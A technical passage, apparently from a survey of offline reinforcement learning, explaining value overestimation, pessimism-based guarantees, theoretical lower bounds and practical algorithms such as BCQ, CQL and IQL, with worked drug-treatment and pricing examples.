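This is the selection effect behind the optimizer's curse, and Q-learning applies it at every update. Suppose the looping state has two recorded actions that both earn 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 records of each, the higher of the two sample averages is expected to be about 0.056, which bootstrapping turns into a value of 5.6. With 10,000 records of each, the value falls to 0.56. More data of the same kind reduces this error, but not the 0.1 gap for an action with no records.

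Addressing this bias doesn't necessarily solve the offline problem. Ostrovski and colleagues used Double DQN, which reduces the bias by selecting the next action with one network and evaluating it with another, but their passive agents still failed. The copied agents also failed with SARSA, which uses the recorded next action in the target instead of taking a maximum.

### Divergence with ideal data

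Value estimates can diverge even when the data cover every state and action. Jiang and Xie present a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy about fitted Q evaluation, which estimates a fixed policy's values through a sequence of regressions, each using targets computed from the previous fit. The sequence can diverge with unlimited data, exact optimisation and a one-parameter linear function class that contains the true value function.

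A small example shows how. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. Each state has one action, every reward is 0, and each state makes up half the data. The function class assigns the values w and 2w to the two states, so w = 0 is exactly right. With γ = 0.9, the target in both states is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. The least-squares fit to these targets is

w_new = (1 × 1.8w + 2 × 1.8w) / (1² + 2²) = 1.08w

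The parameter therefore grows by 8% per round, and after 30 rounds it is about ten times its starting value. This happens even though no action is unseen and the coverage coefficient is at most 2. The parameter grows because the targets are equal in the two states, while every function in the class makes the second value twice the first, which violates Bellman completeness. With a separate value for each state, the fit would match the targets exactly and the values would shrink to zero.

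More data cannot fix this violation. Jiang and Xie point out that enlarging the function class can make it worse, because the class must then also contain the updates of the added functions.

Rising values in an offline experiment don't prove that unseen actions caused the rise. But in Fujimoto and colleagues' concurrent experiment, both agents used the same algorithm and data, and only one agent's values diverged. An unsuitable function class alone therefore probably doesn't explain the divergence.

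### The edge of reach in learned models

A learned transition model may help with the bootstrapping problem, because the learner can try any action in the model and train on the predicted result. Prediction errors build up over long simulated runs, so many methods start from recorded states and simulate only a few steps. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that cutting these runs short brings the bootstrapping problem back.

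Suppose the recorded states are positions from 0 to 10 on a line, each step covers at most one unit, and every simulated run lasts five steps. The learner can reach position 15 only on the fifth step, by starting at 10 and always moving right. The simulated data therefore contain moves into 15 but none out of it, so the value of position 15 is used in targets but never updated directly. Sims and colleagues use the term "edge-of-reach" for states that some policy can reach on the last step but no policy can reach earlier.

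The team replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and kept the short runs. On three datasets for a simulated walking robot, the scores of MOBILE, a leading method, fell from between 88 and 115 to between 7 and 8, where 100 represents expert performance. They should have risen if model error were the main problem. Scores changed much less on three datasets for another simulated robot, HalfCheetah. MOBILE penalises predictions with high model uncertainty, so the penalty is zero under the true dynamics. With a learned model, the penalty tends to be larger far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are also more common, so it had been reducing their influence by accident.

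A simpler test isolated the cause. An agent moved around a plane with known dynamics, in runs of ten steps instead of the full 30. Its performance improved at first, but then it began heading for edge-of-reach states. Its value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy ignored the reward. Supplying correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, eliminated the problem.

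Longer simulated runs reduce the influence of the untrained values. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, point out that after H steps, the target multiplies the final value estimate by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 for five steps and 0.53 for 64. They let each run continue until the model's uncertainty passed a threshold. Their method averaged 80.1 on 12 robot-locomotion datasets with the loosest threshold and 22.5 with the strictest, which made runs shorter. The failures came with value estimates far above the returns the agents earned.

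However, long runs depend more heavily on the learned model. The method averaged 28.8 on six maze datasets, against 64.9 for the best model-based competitor. The dynamics are hard to learn from these datasets because the robot makes contact with its surroundings and the data are narrow.

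## What pessimism guarantees and where it fails

A pessimistic learner can avoid many of these failures by judging each policy on the lowest return consistent with the data, instead of on its estimated return. Pessimism is easiest to see in a bandit with one state, three actions and rewards between 0 and 1. For an action with n records, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of the average reward ± √(log(2/0.05)/(2n)).

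| Action | Records | Average reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| B | 4 | 0.90 | 0.22 to 1 |
| C | 0 | none | 0 to 1 |

The averages favour B. A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of the intervals and picks A.

The same rule fixes the earlier example, in which a learner nearly always chose one of twenty rare drugs over a better standard drug. For a safe comparison of all 21 drugs, their intervals should all hold at once, so each has to be a little wider. A rare drug that worked for all ten of its patients then has a lower bound of about 0.42. The standard drug, with 990 records and a success rate of 60%, has a lower bound of about 0.54, so the learner chooses it.

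### Regret against a well-recorded action

Let R(a) be the true mean reward of action a, R⁻(a) its lower bound, â the action with the highest lower bound, and a⋆ any action we want to compare it with. If the lower bounds are valid, then

R(a⋆) − R(â)

≤ R(a⋆) − R⁻(â)

≤ R(a⋆) − R⁻(a⋆)

The first inequality holds because R⁻(â) is at most R(â), and the second because no action has a higher lower bound than â. So the regret is at most the amount by which R exceeds R⁻ for the comparison action, which is at most the width of that action's interval. This bound doesn't depend on the uncertainty about any other action. Jiang and Xie present this as a general lesson about optimising lower bounds.

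In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call the part of the regret that pessimism removes "spurious correlation". It is the selection effect behind the optimizer's curse. They call the remaining part "intrinsic uncertainty", and it concerns only the comparison policy.

This is why single-policy coverage is enough. The policy of always taking action a has a coverage coefficient of C = 1/d^D(a), so a dataset of n records contains about n/C records of a. At confidence level 1 − δ, the interval's half-width is therefore about √(C log(2/δ)/(2n)). In the three-action example, the coefficient is about 1.0004 for A and 2,501 for B. The proof guarantees that the learner does at most 0.03 worse than A and at most 0.78 worse than B. The second guarantee is weak. The intervals give a tighter limit of 0.41 on the shortfall from B, because A earns at least 0.59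 and B earns at most 1.

### A penalty at every state-action pair

In a bandit, the learner can measure coverage by counting records. In a multi-step problem, a policy's coverage coefficient depends on which states it visits, and so on transitions the learner doesn't know. Jiang and Xie point out that this rules out the obvious approach of subtracting the coverage-based error bound from each policy's estimated return.

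Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each state-action pair. It works backwards from the last of H visits. At visit h, it fits a regression to predict r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′), the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It then subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s, a) from each prediction and limits the result to the range of possible returns. In each state, PEVI chooses the action with the highest resulting value. That value becomes V̂ₕ(s), which the regression for visit h − 1 uses.

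In the earlier two-visit example, a network estimated the value of the untried drug D as 2, and bootstrapping passed this error back to drug B. With a valid penalty, D's estimated value cannot exceed its true value of 0. B's target is then correct, and the learner chooses A.

A penalty is valid if, with high probability, it is at least as large as the regression's error at every pair. Each penalised value then falls short of its correct one-step update by some amount ι, which lies between 0 and 2Γ. Jin and colleagues' decomposition of the regret gives

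regret ≤ E_π⋆[ Σₕ ιₕ ] − E_π̂[ Σₕ ιₕ ] ≤ 2 E_π⋆[ Σₕ Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

We can drop the term for the learned policy π̂ because it has a minus sign and ι is never negative. The final bound therefore averages the penalty only over the pairs that the comparison policy visits.

For linear functions of features φ, the penalty is

Γ(s, a) = β √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ), where Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ, summed over the records

Λ is the identity matrix I plus n times the feature covariance matrix, so the penalty is roughly β√(coverage coefficient / n) for each pair. If every pair has its own feature, a pair with N records gets a penalty of β/√(N + 1), which is 0.01β for A, 0.45β for B and β for C. Shared features can lower the penalty for an unseen pair. When 500 patients took only one blood-pressure drug and 500 took only the other, the combination has a penalty of 0.063β, although nobody took both. PEVI subtracts the same quantity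 that online algorithms often add to their estimates to encourage exploration.

The multiplier β is of order dH, ignoring a logarithm, where d is the number of features. If the data cover the best policy's features well, the regret is at most of order d^(3/2) H²/√K for K trajectories, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. This holds even if the policy that collected the data is poor overall. With deterministic transitions and a separate feature for each state-action pair, the bound depends only on how many records lie along the best course of treatment, and the learned policy can be much better than the average physician. Jin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least proportional to the average of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along the best policy's path. Their upper bound matches this lower bound up to β and constants.

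These results need no coverage assumption, but they do need other assumptions. The rewards and next states must come from the process the learner will face and depend only on the recorded state and action, so hidden confounding breaks the guarantee. The one-step update of every function, including functions outside the class, must also be linear in the features. Bellman completeness isn't enough because subtracting a penalty can take a function out of the class. According to Jiang and Xie, this stronger condition holds only if the rewards and transition probabilities are themselves linear in the known features. The learner also needs a valid error bound at every state-action pair, which linear regression provides but neural networks generally do not. A common workaround is to treat a network's last layer as the features, but the guarantee is then lost.

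### The worst value function that fits the data

Penalising each state-action pair separately can be too pessimistic. In an earlier one-step example, a policy visited pairs with features (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally often, so errors in the poorly covered second coefficient cancelled in its return. The coverage coefficient is 1.01 for the policy's mean features but 101 for each pair, so PEVI's penalty is ten times larger than needed to cover the uncertainty about the return.

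Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism only to the return from the starting state. For each candidate policy π, they keep every function in the class F whose estimated Bellman error is below a threshold. These functions form the version space F_π. The lowest return that any of them predicts is the policy's lower bound, and the learner chooses the policy with the highest one:

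π̂ = argmax_π min_{f ∈ F_π} J_f(π)

In the example above, the same function must give the values of both pairs. Lowering its second coefficient reduces the value of (1, 1) and raises that of (1, −1) by the same amount, so the lower bound on the return stays tight.

Estimating the Bellman error by the mean squared difference between a value function's predictions and their targets can favor a false function over the correct one. Suppose a treatment leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, so without discounting the treatment is worth 1. The correct value function misses its target by 1 at every first visit and is exact at the second. A false function that values the two states at 0.5 and 1.5 misses by 0.5 at each visit. If each visit makes up half the data, the mean squared error is 0.5 for the correct function and 0.25 for the false one. To correct for this, Xie and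 colleagues subtract the smallest loss that any function in the class achieves on the same targets. The correct function's estimated Bellman error then falls to zero, while the false one keeps its error at the second visit. This works only if the class contains a good predictor of the targets, which Bellman completeness ensures.

The resulting guarantee holds for any comparison policy π_c among the set Π of candidates:

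J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C_{π_c} log(|F||Π|/δ) / n )

This bound has the same form as the earlier one for evaluating a single policy, except that it also includes the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. The only coverage coefficient in it is that of the comparison policy.

Jiang and Xie separate the roles of the two assumptions about F. Realizability must hold for every candidate policy, because if F doesn't contain a bad policy's true value function, the supposed lower bound for that policy can be too high and the learner may choose that policy. Bellman completeness has to hold only for the comparison policy, where it keeps the lower bound from being needlessly low.

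Xie and colleagues also show that the regret bound grows by only a limited amount when the comparison policy occasionally leaves the data. Suppose the data cover the policy well except for 1% of its occupancy, which lies outside their support. The policy's largest density ratio is then infinite, but with γ = 0.9 and a largest possible return of 10, the uncovered part adds at most 1.9 to the regret bound. It adds less if the functions in the version space nearly agree on that part.

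The constants in the proof are large. With a million candidate functions, a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and a million records, the threshold in the theorem is about 0.43 for the same returns. At that threshold, the version space keeps functions with a root-mean-square Bellman error of around 0.65, which can shift the estimated return by 6.5. Worst-case constants are rarely tight, and they help little in deciding how pessimistic to be on a real dataset.

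Searching over all policies and functions is also impractical, so Xie and colleagues give a version that alternates between the two. It finds the worst function for the current policy, shifts the policy towards actions that this function rates highly, and repeats. Switching fully to the highest-rated actions would not work because the worst function changes with the policy. For each course of treatment, the learner picks one of these policies at random and follows it throughout. The method is efficient for linear functions, but its guarantee is somewhat weaker and requires completeness across all the policies it may produce.

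### Learning without uniform overlap

For one-step decisions, a learner can apply pessimism without any value function. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) importance-weights the rewards using the known propensities, computes a lower confidence bound on each policy's value, and chooses the policy with the highest bound. Its guarantee depends only on the propensities of the best policy's actions and on how complex the set of candidate policies is, whereas earlier methods assumed strict positivity for every action.

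A logging policy that learns as it collects data may choose some actions less and less often. Suppose a system gives drug B to the t-th patient with probability 1/(t + 1) and drug A otherwise. After 10,000 patients, about nine have received B. If both drugs work half the time, the importance-weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.005 for always giving A and about 0.5 for always giving B. The error for B doesn't shrink as patients are added, because the weights on B's outcomes grow in proportion to the number of patients. A guarantee that depends on the smallest propensity is therefore useless here. *Policy learning "without" overlap* proves that a pessimistic method learns efficiently if the propensities of the best actions stay above some fixed level, however fast the others shrink. That condition holds if A is the better drug but fails if B is, because B's propensity falls toward zero.

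The proof is difficult because the weights have no upper limit and the records depend on one another. Standard confidence bounds don't allow for this, so the paper derives a new one that scales with the estimate's observed variability.

### Better actions that the data do not cover

Suppose action C in the opening example has a true mean of 0.95. The pessimistic learner picks A and loses an average of 0.35 per decision. If the logging policy never takes C, no method can guarantee a better result, however many records it has, as in the earlier example of the two hospitals. Still, a physician with good pharmacological reasons to expect C to work would be right to object to choosing A.

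B differs because its average was already the highest. If that average stayed at 0.90, B would need only 19 records in total for its lower bound to overtake A's. Fifteen more trials of B could therefore change the decision, while 10,000 more records of A would not. Pessimism ranks the policies an analyst can choose now, but it doesn't determine whether a small experiment would be worth more than any of them.

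### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

Outside pessimistic learning, maximising return is the same as minimising regret, because regret is the best achievable return, which is fixed, minus the policy's return. Jiang and Xie point out that the two objectives are no longer equivalent when the learner considers the worst environment consistent with the data. The best achievable return differs between environments, so the environment where a policy has the lowest return need not be the one where it has the highest regret.

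Suppose the only actions are A, which is known to earn 0.6, and C, which could earn anything from 0 to 1. Maximising the worst-case return means always choosing A, but if C earns 1, this policy's regret is 0.4. A policy that chooses C 40% of the time has a regret of 0.24 whether C earns 0 or 1. No policy has a smaller worst-case regret, but this one guarantees a return of only 0.36.

Maximizing the guaranteed return avoids the untested action entirely, while the other form of caution uses it in two decisions out of five. Jiang and Xie say the choice between them should depend on the decision-maker's preferences. For a hospital with an acceptable current treatment, the guaranteed return seems the more natural goal, since giving 40% of patients an untested drug only makes sense if missing a better treatment is as bad as harming patients by the same amount.

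A third option is to maximise the worst-case improvement over a fixed reference policy, such as current practice. The reference policy's improvement over itself is zero in every environment, so the chosen policy's worst-case improvement is at least zero. The chosen policy therefore never does worse than the reference policy, as long as the true environment is among those considered.

### Coverage and realizability are not enough

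Both routes to a multi-step guarantee assume that the function class contains the right value functions, and both make further assumptions about the value functions. Ordinary regression can learn the true function if the class contains it and the data cover the relevant inputs. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that the corresponding assumptions would not be enough in offline reinforcement learning.

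Jiang and Xie report that Foster, Krishnamurthy, Simchi-Levi and Xu proved in 2021 that accurate evaluation of a policy can require an impractically large dataset, even if the function class contains the policy's true value function and the policy's coverage coefficient is bounded. Bounded density ratios are a stronger requirement than coverage of the feature directions, which was all the data had in the earlier counterexample where the error doubled at every step. Pessimism can't get around the 2021 result, because if the data can't determine a policy's return, any valid lower bound on that return must be loose.

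Che's overview of linear function classes includes a 2024 result by Tkachuk and colleagues that whole trajectories from a behaviour policy make learning feasible if the data cover all policies and the class contains all their value functions. Whole trajectories are not enough if the data cover only one policy and the class contains only that policy's value function.

### Four value functions and a hidden division of states

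Many practical methods, including conservative Q-learning, estimate Q⋆, the value of each state-action pair when all later actions are optimal. Their function class must therefore contain Q⋆, but it need not contain the value function of every policy. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove that a class containing Q⋆ is not enough, even when combined with Bellman completeness and coverage of the best policy.

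Their counterexample has three steps. At the start, the learner chooses u or v. One of these earns 1/2 on average and leads to a random state in group A, while the other earns 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in group B. Each group contains m states, and nothing about a state indicates its group. Every state has only one action, which earns nothing and leads to a final state, s_A from group A or s_B from group B. There the learner chooses among x, y and z:

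| Final state | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_A | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| s_B | 0 | −2 | 1 |

In half of the possible environments, x and y trade places. The environments also differ in whether u or v leads to group B and in how the 2m middle states divide into groups. The best policy takes the action that leads to group B and then takes z, for a total of 3/2 + Δ.

The behaviour policy picks u and v equally often and always takes z at the end. It therefore visits everything on the best policy's path at least half as often as the best policy does, so the coverage coefficient is at most 2.

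Four functions are enough for both realizability and completeness. The best final reward is 1 in either final state, so every middle state in either group has an optimal value of 1. The first-step values are 3/2 for one action and 3/2 + Δ for the other. The class needs two versions of the first step, depending on which action is better, and two versions of the last step, depending on whether x or y is the bad action.

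The data never show x or y at the end, so a learner that guesses between them at s_A earns −1/2 on average, and z is the safer choice. But with z, a course through group A earns only 1/2 in total. The learner therefore has to find out which first action leads to group B. It can do this in two ways:

- It can compare the rewards of u and v. Telling a mean of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² records, or about 10,000 if Δ is 0.01.
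- It can match records. One record might show u leading to a certain middle state, and another might show that state leading to s_B. With n records of each kind, the expected number of matches is n²/(2m), so the learner needs about √(2m) of each. With a million middle states, that is 1,000.

If neither works, the learner has to guess, and on average it loses (1 + Δ)/2. Liu, Snyder and Wei prove that to bring the expected regret down to ε, any algorithm needs a number of records of at least the order of

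(1/ε) · min{ √|S|, 1/Δ² }

where |S| is the number of states. With enough states and a small enough Δ, this exceeds any fixed number, although the class has four functions and the coverage coefficient is at most 2. The independent records matter in this simple version, because one whole trajectory would connect the first action to the final state. A more elaborate construction extends the result to whole trajectories, with a requirement that can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

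Confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ ordinarily lowers the return by Δ, but here it lowers the return by 1 + Δ. Q⋆ is the value of an action when all later behaviour is optimal, so for the wrong first action it includes a reward of 1 at s_A that the learner could collect only by taking an action missing from the data.

This doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues' guarantee, which requires the function class to contain the value function of every candidate policy. The value of always finishing with z is 0 in group A and 1 in group B, so the class would need a different function for every possible division of the middle states into these groups. With a million middle states, the natural logarithm of the number of functions would be about 693,000, compared with 1.4 for four functions, and the guarantee would require far more data.

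Liu, Snyder and Wei place their result among several earlier ones:

| Class contains | Data cover | Further assumption | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q^π for every policy | All policies | None | No |
| Q^π for every policy | One policy | Bellman completeness | Yes |
| Q⋆ | All policies | Bellman completeness | Yes |
| Q⋆ | One policy | Bellman completeness, linear class | Yes |
| Q⋆ | One policy | Bellman completeness, general class | No |

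### Choosing among the functions that remain

In the counterexample, the learner can narrow Q⋆ down to a few functions and still not know which action to take. How it applies pessimism to those functions also matters. Suppose there are two actions, x and y, and two remaining functions. The first function gives x a value of 1 and y a value of 0, and the second gives x 0.49 and y 0.51. A learner that compares the actions by their worst values picks x, because its worst value is 0.49 and y's is 0. Many methods based on Q⋆ instead pick the function with the lowest optimal value, here the second, and follow its best action, y. Choosing y loses 1 if the first function is correct, while choosing x loses only 0.02 if the second is correct.

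These methods use the riskier order because each candidate Q⋆ generally gives the value of only its own best policy. They can also miss a safe compromise. Suppose action x is worth 1 and action y is worth 0 under one candidate function, the values are reversed under another, and action z is worth 0.99 under both. These methods would miss z because it is not the best action under either function. Liu, Snyder and Wei propose a rule that would choose z. The rule selects the policy, or random mixture of policies, with the smallest worst-case regret over the remaining environments, giving less weight to environments whose own best policies the data cover poorly.

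Their analysis bounds the regret by two terms, one for the difficulty of this decision and one for the error in estimating Q⋆. Completeness and coverage of the best policy control the second term. Controlling the first requires additional structure in the problem, and they identify three kinds that suffice.

One condition is a clear gap, Δ, between the values of the best and second-best actions in every state. If Δ were 0.25 in the counterexample, 1/Δ² would be only 16, and a small dataset would be enough to tell which first action was better. Their rule benefits from a large gap without needing its size as an input. With continuous actions, the second-best action can be arbitrarily close to the best, so a condition on how quickly the value falls away from the optimum can replace the gap.

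The other kind of structure comes from changing the objective. If the learner is penalised for departing from a reference policy, the best policy changes smoothly with the values, so a small error in Q⋆ can't switch it abruptly from one action to another. The number of records needed then grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in the previous analysis of such penalties. But ε here measures regret on the penalised objective, and the guarantee gets worse as the penalty gets weaker.

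Bellman completeness, the estimation condition, also has two substitutes. One is a second function class that contains the best policy's density ratio, d^π⋆/d^D. The other is a low-rank structure in the Bellman errors, which requires a dataset where each entry consists of two independent records from the same randomly drawn policy. Any of the three estimation conditions can be combined with any of the three decision conditions, and earlier work had covered only two of the nine combinations.

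## How practical offline algorithms treat unseen actions

Practical algorithms use neural networks, which rarely come with the valid error bounds that pessimistic guarantees need, so the algorithms rely on cruder methods. They differ mainly in how they treat state-action pairs missing from the data.

We can test offline algorithms on the earlier two-visit example. Drug A, worth 1, is the better first choice, but ordinary Q-learning chooses drug B because it assigns a value of 2 to drug D, a second-visit option that never appears in the data. D is actually worth 0, the same as drug C, the second-visit drug that was recorded.

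### Staying near the recorded actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the method that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed in 2018, rules D out. It fits a model G of the physicians' choices and considers only the actions that G rates as common enough. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the rule for discrete actions:

π(s) = argmax Q(s, a) over actions with G(a | s) ≥ τ · max_a′ G(a′ | s)

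With τ = 0.3, an action must be at least 30% as common as the most common action in that state to be eligible. The same restriction applies to the maximum in the target, so B's target uses C's value and the learner picks A. For continuous actions, BCQ draws candidates from a generative model of the data, and a second network adjusts each one slightly. The method assumes that a good action is among the common ones, so if D were the best drug, BCQ could not learn to select it from any number of records.

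Kumar and colleagues' BEAR (2019) restricts which actions the policy may take but not how often. Suppose physicians give a good drug to 10% of patients and a poor one to the rest. A policy that has to resemble their habits gives mostly the poor drug, whereas a policy that only has to stay inside the support can give everyone the good one. BEAR solves

max_π E_s E_{a∼π}[ min_j Q_j(s, a) ] subject to MMD(π, π_D) ≤ ε

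The Q_j are a few separately trained value networks. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two distributions using samples from each. With only a few samples, it is only weakly sensitive to differences in how often actions occur, but strongly sensitive to actions far from any recorded one. It can therefore roughly substitute for a support test, but it does not protect against errors on actions that are supported but rare.

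TD3+BC (2021) does evaluate unseen actions but subtracts a penalty for distance. Its policy μ minimises

−α E[ Q̄(s, μ(s)) ] + E[ (μ(s) − a)² ]

where a is the recorded action and Q̄ is the value estimate divided by its typical size. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* points out that the squared term equals the squared distance from the mean recorded action, plus a constant. If Q̄ rises with slope g, the policy therefore settles αg/2 beyond that mean. With a mean dose of 10 mg, a slope of 0.4 per mg and α = 2.5, it prescribes 10.5 mg. However, the mean can itself be an action that nobody took. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half one metre to the right, the penalty is smallest for driving straight at it.

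### Small changes at each step, large changes over many

These constraints compare actions within a state and don't directly limit which states the policy reaches. Suppose physicians raise a patient's dose at half of all visits, and the learned policy raises it every time. At each visit, the learned policy is only twice as likely as the physicians to raise the dose, and this action passes BCQ's threshold. After ten visits, every patient under the learned policy is on the highest dose, which only one in 1,024 of the physicians' patients reached.

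The ratios multiply across steps, as the trajectory weights do in Jiang and Xie's bound, so even a limit of 1.1 per step allows a ratio of 117 after 50 steps. The constraint also weakens in the states where it matters most. A model of the physicians' choices has few records to learn from at the highest dose, so identifying unusual actions there requires extrapolation too.

### Lowering the values of unseen actions

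Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free and changes the values. It minimises

α( E_s[ log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) ] − E_D[ Q(s, a) ] ) + ½ E_D[ ( Q(s, a) − target )² ]

The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the highest value in the state, so it pushes down any action with a high estimate. The next term pushes the recorded actions back up. With a separate value for each pair, setting the derivative to zero gives, for a recorded action,

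Q(s, a) = target − α( p(a | s)/π_D(a | s) − 1 )

where p(a | s) is exp Q(s, a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all actions in the state. Suppose two actions both have a target of 1 and α is 0.1. If one of them makes up 10% of the records in that state, its value settles at 0.69. If it makes up 1%, its value settles at −0.58, while the common action stays near 1. An action with no records has no target to hold it up, so in a table its value falls without limit. In the drug example, D drops below C and the learner picks A.

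The formula depends on the action's share of the records, not on the total number of records. For a fixed α, a million records in the same proportions would leave the rare action at −0.58, even though its value would then be known precisely. With that much data, a penalty based on a confidence interval would be close to zero. α is also hard to choose. Rawat tried 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 on a pricing problem and settled on 0.1, because larger values made the policy copy the behaviour policy's action in most states.

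A small example from Rawat shows how caution can lead to the wrong choice. An operator can keep or replace an engine at low or high mileage. The log has forty records of each combination except replacement at high mileage, for which it has none. Replacement is the best action there, worth 4.31 against 4.08 for keeping the engine. CQL values the missing combination at −2.78. Fitted Q-iteration, which has no protection against unseen actions, values it at 0 only because a small regularising term pulls unsupported entries to zero. Both methods value keeping the high-mileage engine at about 2, so both choose to keep it. Replacement is also worth 4.31 at low mileage, where the log includes it. An analyst who knew that the old engine's mileage stops mattering after replacement could have used those records to fill the gap.

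CQL's low values can also cause trouble when training continues online. de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, found that policies from CQL and IQL (described below) often got worse as soon as online training began, and that a much larger dataset did not prevent the drop. Their method shapes the slope of the value function instead of its level. It penalises the difference between ∇_a Q(s, a) and a multiple of ∇_a log π_D(a | s), the direction in which recorded actions become more common, so that the values of unseen actions rise towards the data. On all six tasks they tried, online training began without a drop in performance. However, the penalty applies partly at random actions, where the fitted estimate of ∇_a log π_D must also extrapolate.

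### Learning values only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates an unrecorded action while it learns values. It fits a state value V to the recorded actions and uses V in the target for Q:

V minimises E_D[ |τ − 1(u < 0)| u² ], where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q minimises E_D[ ( r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) )² ]

The term 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions, and raising τ moves V towards the value of the best one. If a state has two equally common actions worth 0 and 1, V equals τ. At the second visit in the drug example, V is 0, the value of C, whatever the network predicts for D.

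V stays far below the maximum if the best action is rare. When the action worth 1 makes up 1% of the records, τ = 0.9 gives a V of only 0.08. Raising τ to 0.999 gives 0.91, but V then also follows the noise in the highest estimates.

IQL still has to turn its values into a policy. The usual way is advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the records but gives more weight to the better actions:

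maximise E_D[ exp( β(Q(s, a) − V(s)) ) log π(a | s) ]

Some extrapolation remains. The policy has to act in states missing from the data, and a policy that outputs a single Gaussian may centre it on an unrecorded action between two recorded ones. Many implementations also replace AWR with a rule that follows the gradient of Q or picks the action with the highest Q-value, which does require evaluating unseen actions. Errors in those evaluations can make the policy choose a worse action, but they cannot feed back into the learned values.

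### Taking the lowest of several estimates

SAC-N trains N value networks and uses the lowest estimate in the target. Chenreddy and Delage give it as

r + γ( min_i Q_i(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) )

where the last term favours more random policies. The method assumes that the networks disagree where data are missing. Suppose their estimates for D average 2 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. With two networks, the lower estimate averages 1.44. Ignoring the randomness term and with γ = 0.9, B's target is then 1.29, and the learner still prefers B to A. With ten networks, the lowest averages 0.46, B's target falls to 0.41, and the learner picks A. If all the networks share the same error, adding more of them doesn't help.

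Large ensembles take a lot of computation, so a refinement called EDAC adds a term that pushes the networks' action gradients apart, aiming to get enough disagreement from fewer networks. Chenreddy and Delage also object that ensembles often mix uncertainty due to missing data with ordinary randomness in outcomes, and that taking the minimum separately for each action ignores how the errors are related. If one network assigns two actions values of 1 and 3 and another assigns them 3 and 1, a policy that takes each action half the time is worth 2 under both networks, but the separate minimums give it a value of 1. Chenreddy and Delage's method takes the worst case over sets of whole value vectors, which can preserve such relationships.

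### Conditioning on a high return

Return-conditioned supervised learning fits a policy π(a | s, R̂) without a value function, where R̂ is the total reward that followed in the recorded data. To run the policy, the operator sets a high target return and subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. The Decision Transformer does this with a sequence model over past states, actions and returns. RvS uses a small ordinary network, and Rawat reports that it matches the Decision Transformer on most of the standard robot-locomotion datasets, so the conditioning seems to matter more than the architecture.

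Because the policy is trained by imitation, it is unlikely to choose D. But a target return higher than any in the data is also an unseen input, and the training objective does not constrain how the policy responds to it. Chance outcomes cause a separate problem. Suppose drug A always gives a return of 5, while drug B gives 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Only B has ever produced a return of 10, so a policy conditioned on 10 chooses B and gets an average return of 1.

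### Penalties and halts in learned models

A learner with a fitted transition model can try D inside the model, where the prediction may be wrong. MOPO (2020) trains on a penalised reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

MOPO subtracts λu from the predicted reward, where u is the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble predicts for the next state. In MOReL (2020), if the models' predictions for a state-action pair differ by more than a threshold, the pair leads to a halt state with a large negative reward and no way out. Suppose a known drug earns a reward of 1, and the models predict a reward of 5 for an untested drug D, with u = 2. With λ = 1, MOPO gives D a reward of 3 and chooses it over the known drug. If the models disagree about D by more than MOReL's threshold, choosing D leads to the halt state, so MOReL avoids it.

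Both methods rely on uncertainty estimates being high wherever the model is wrong, but models fitted to the same records can agree on a wrong prediction. Sims and colleagues' experiments with perfect dynamics showed that removing model error doesn't guarantee success either.

### A pricing experiment with varied coverage

Rawat compares several of these methods on one simulated problem. A retailer has 30 units of stock and 20 periods in which to sell them, and chooses among ten prices while demand moves between four levels. Unsold units cost $2 each. The behaviour policy centres its choices on a sensible price for each demand level, but sometimes picks a price uniformly at random. Each method learned from 500 selling seasons, with 20 repetitions. The scores below show each method's return as a percentage of the optimal policy's return, at different rates of random pricing.

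| Method | 15% random | 5% and 30% random | 90% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RvS | 97.0 | about 95–97 | 86 |
| Imitation | 96.8 | 95–97 | 95–97 |
| Decision Transformer | 96.3 | about 95–97 | 86 |
| CQL | 92.6 | near 92 | near 92 |
| BCQ, discrete version | 92.0 | near 92 | 25.6 |
| IQL, modified | 91.8 | near 92 | near 92 |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 24.7 | 17–27 | 17–27 |

BCQ collapses because its threshold applies to the ratio between each price's probability and that of the most likely price. At 90% random pricing, every price has a probability of at least 9% and the most likely price only about 12%, so every price passes any threshold below about 0.7. BCQ then reduces to Q-learning with no restriction on actions.

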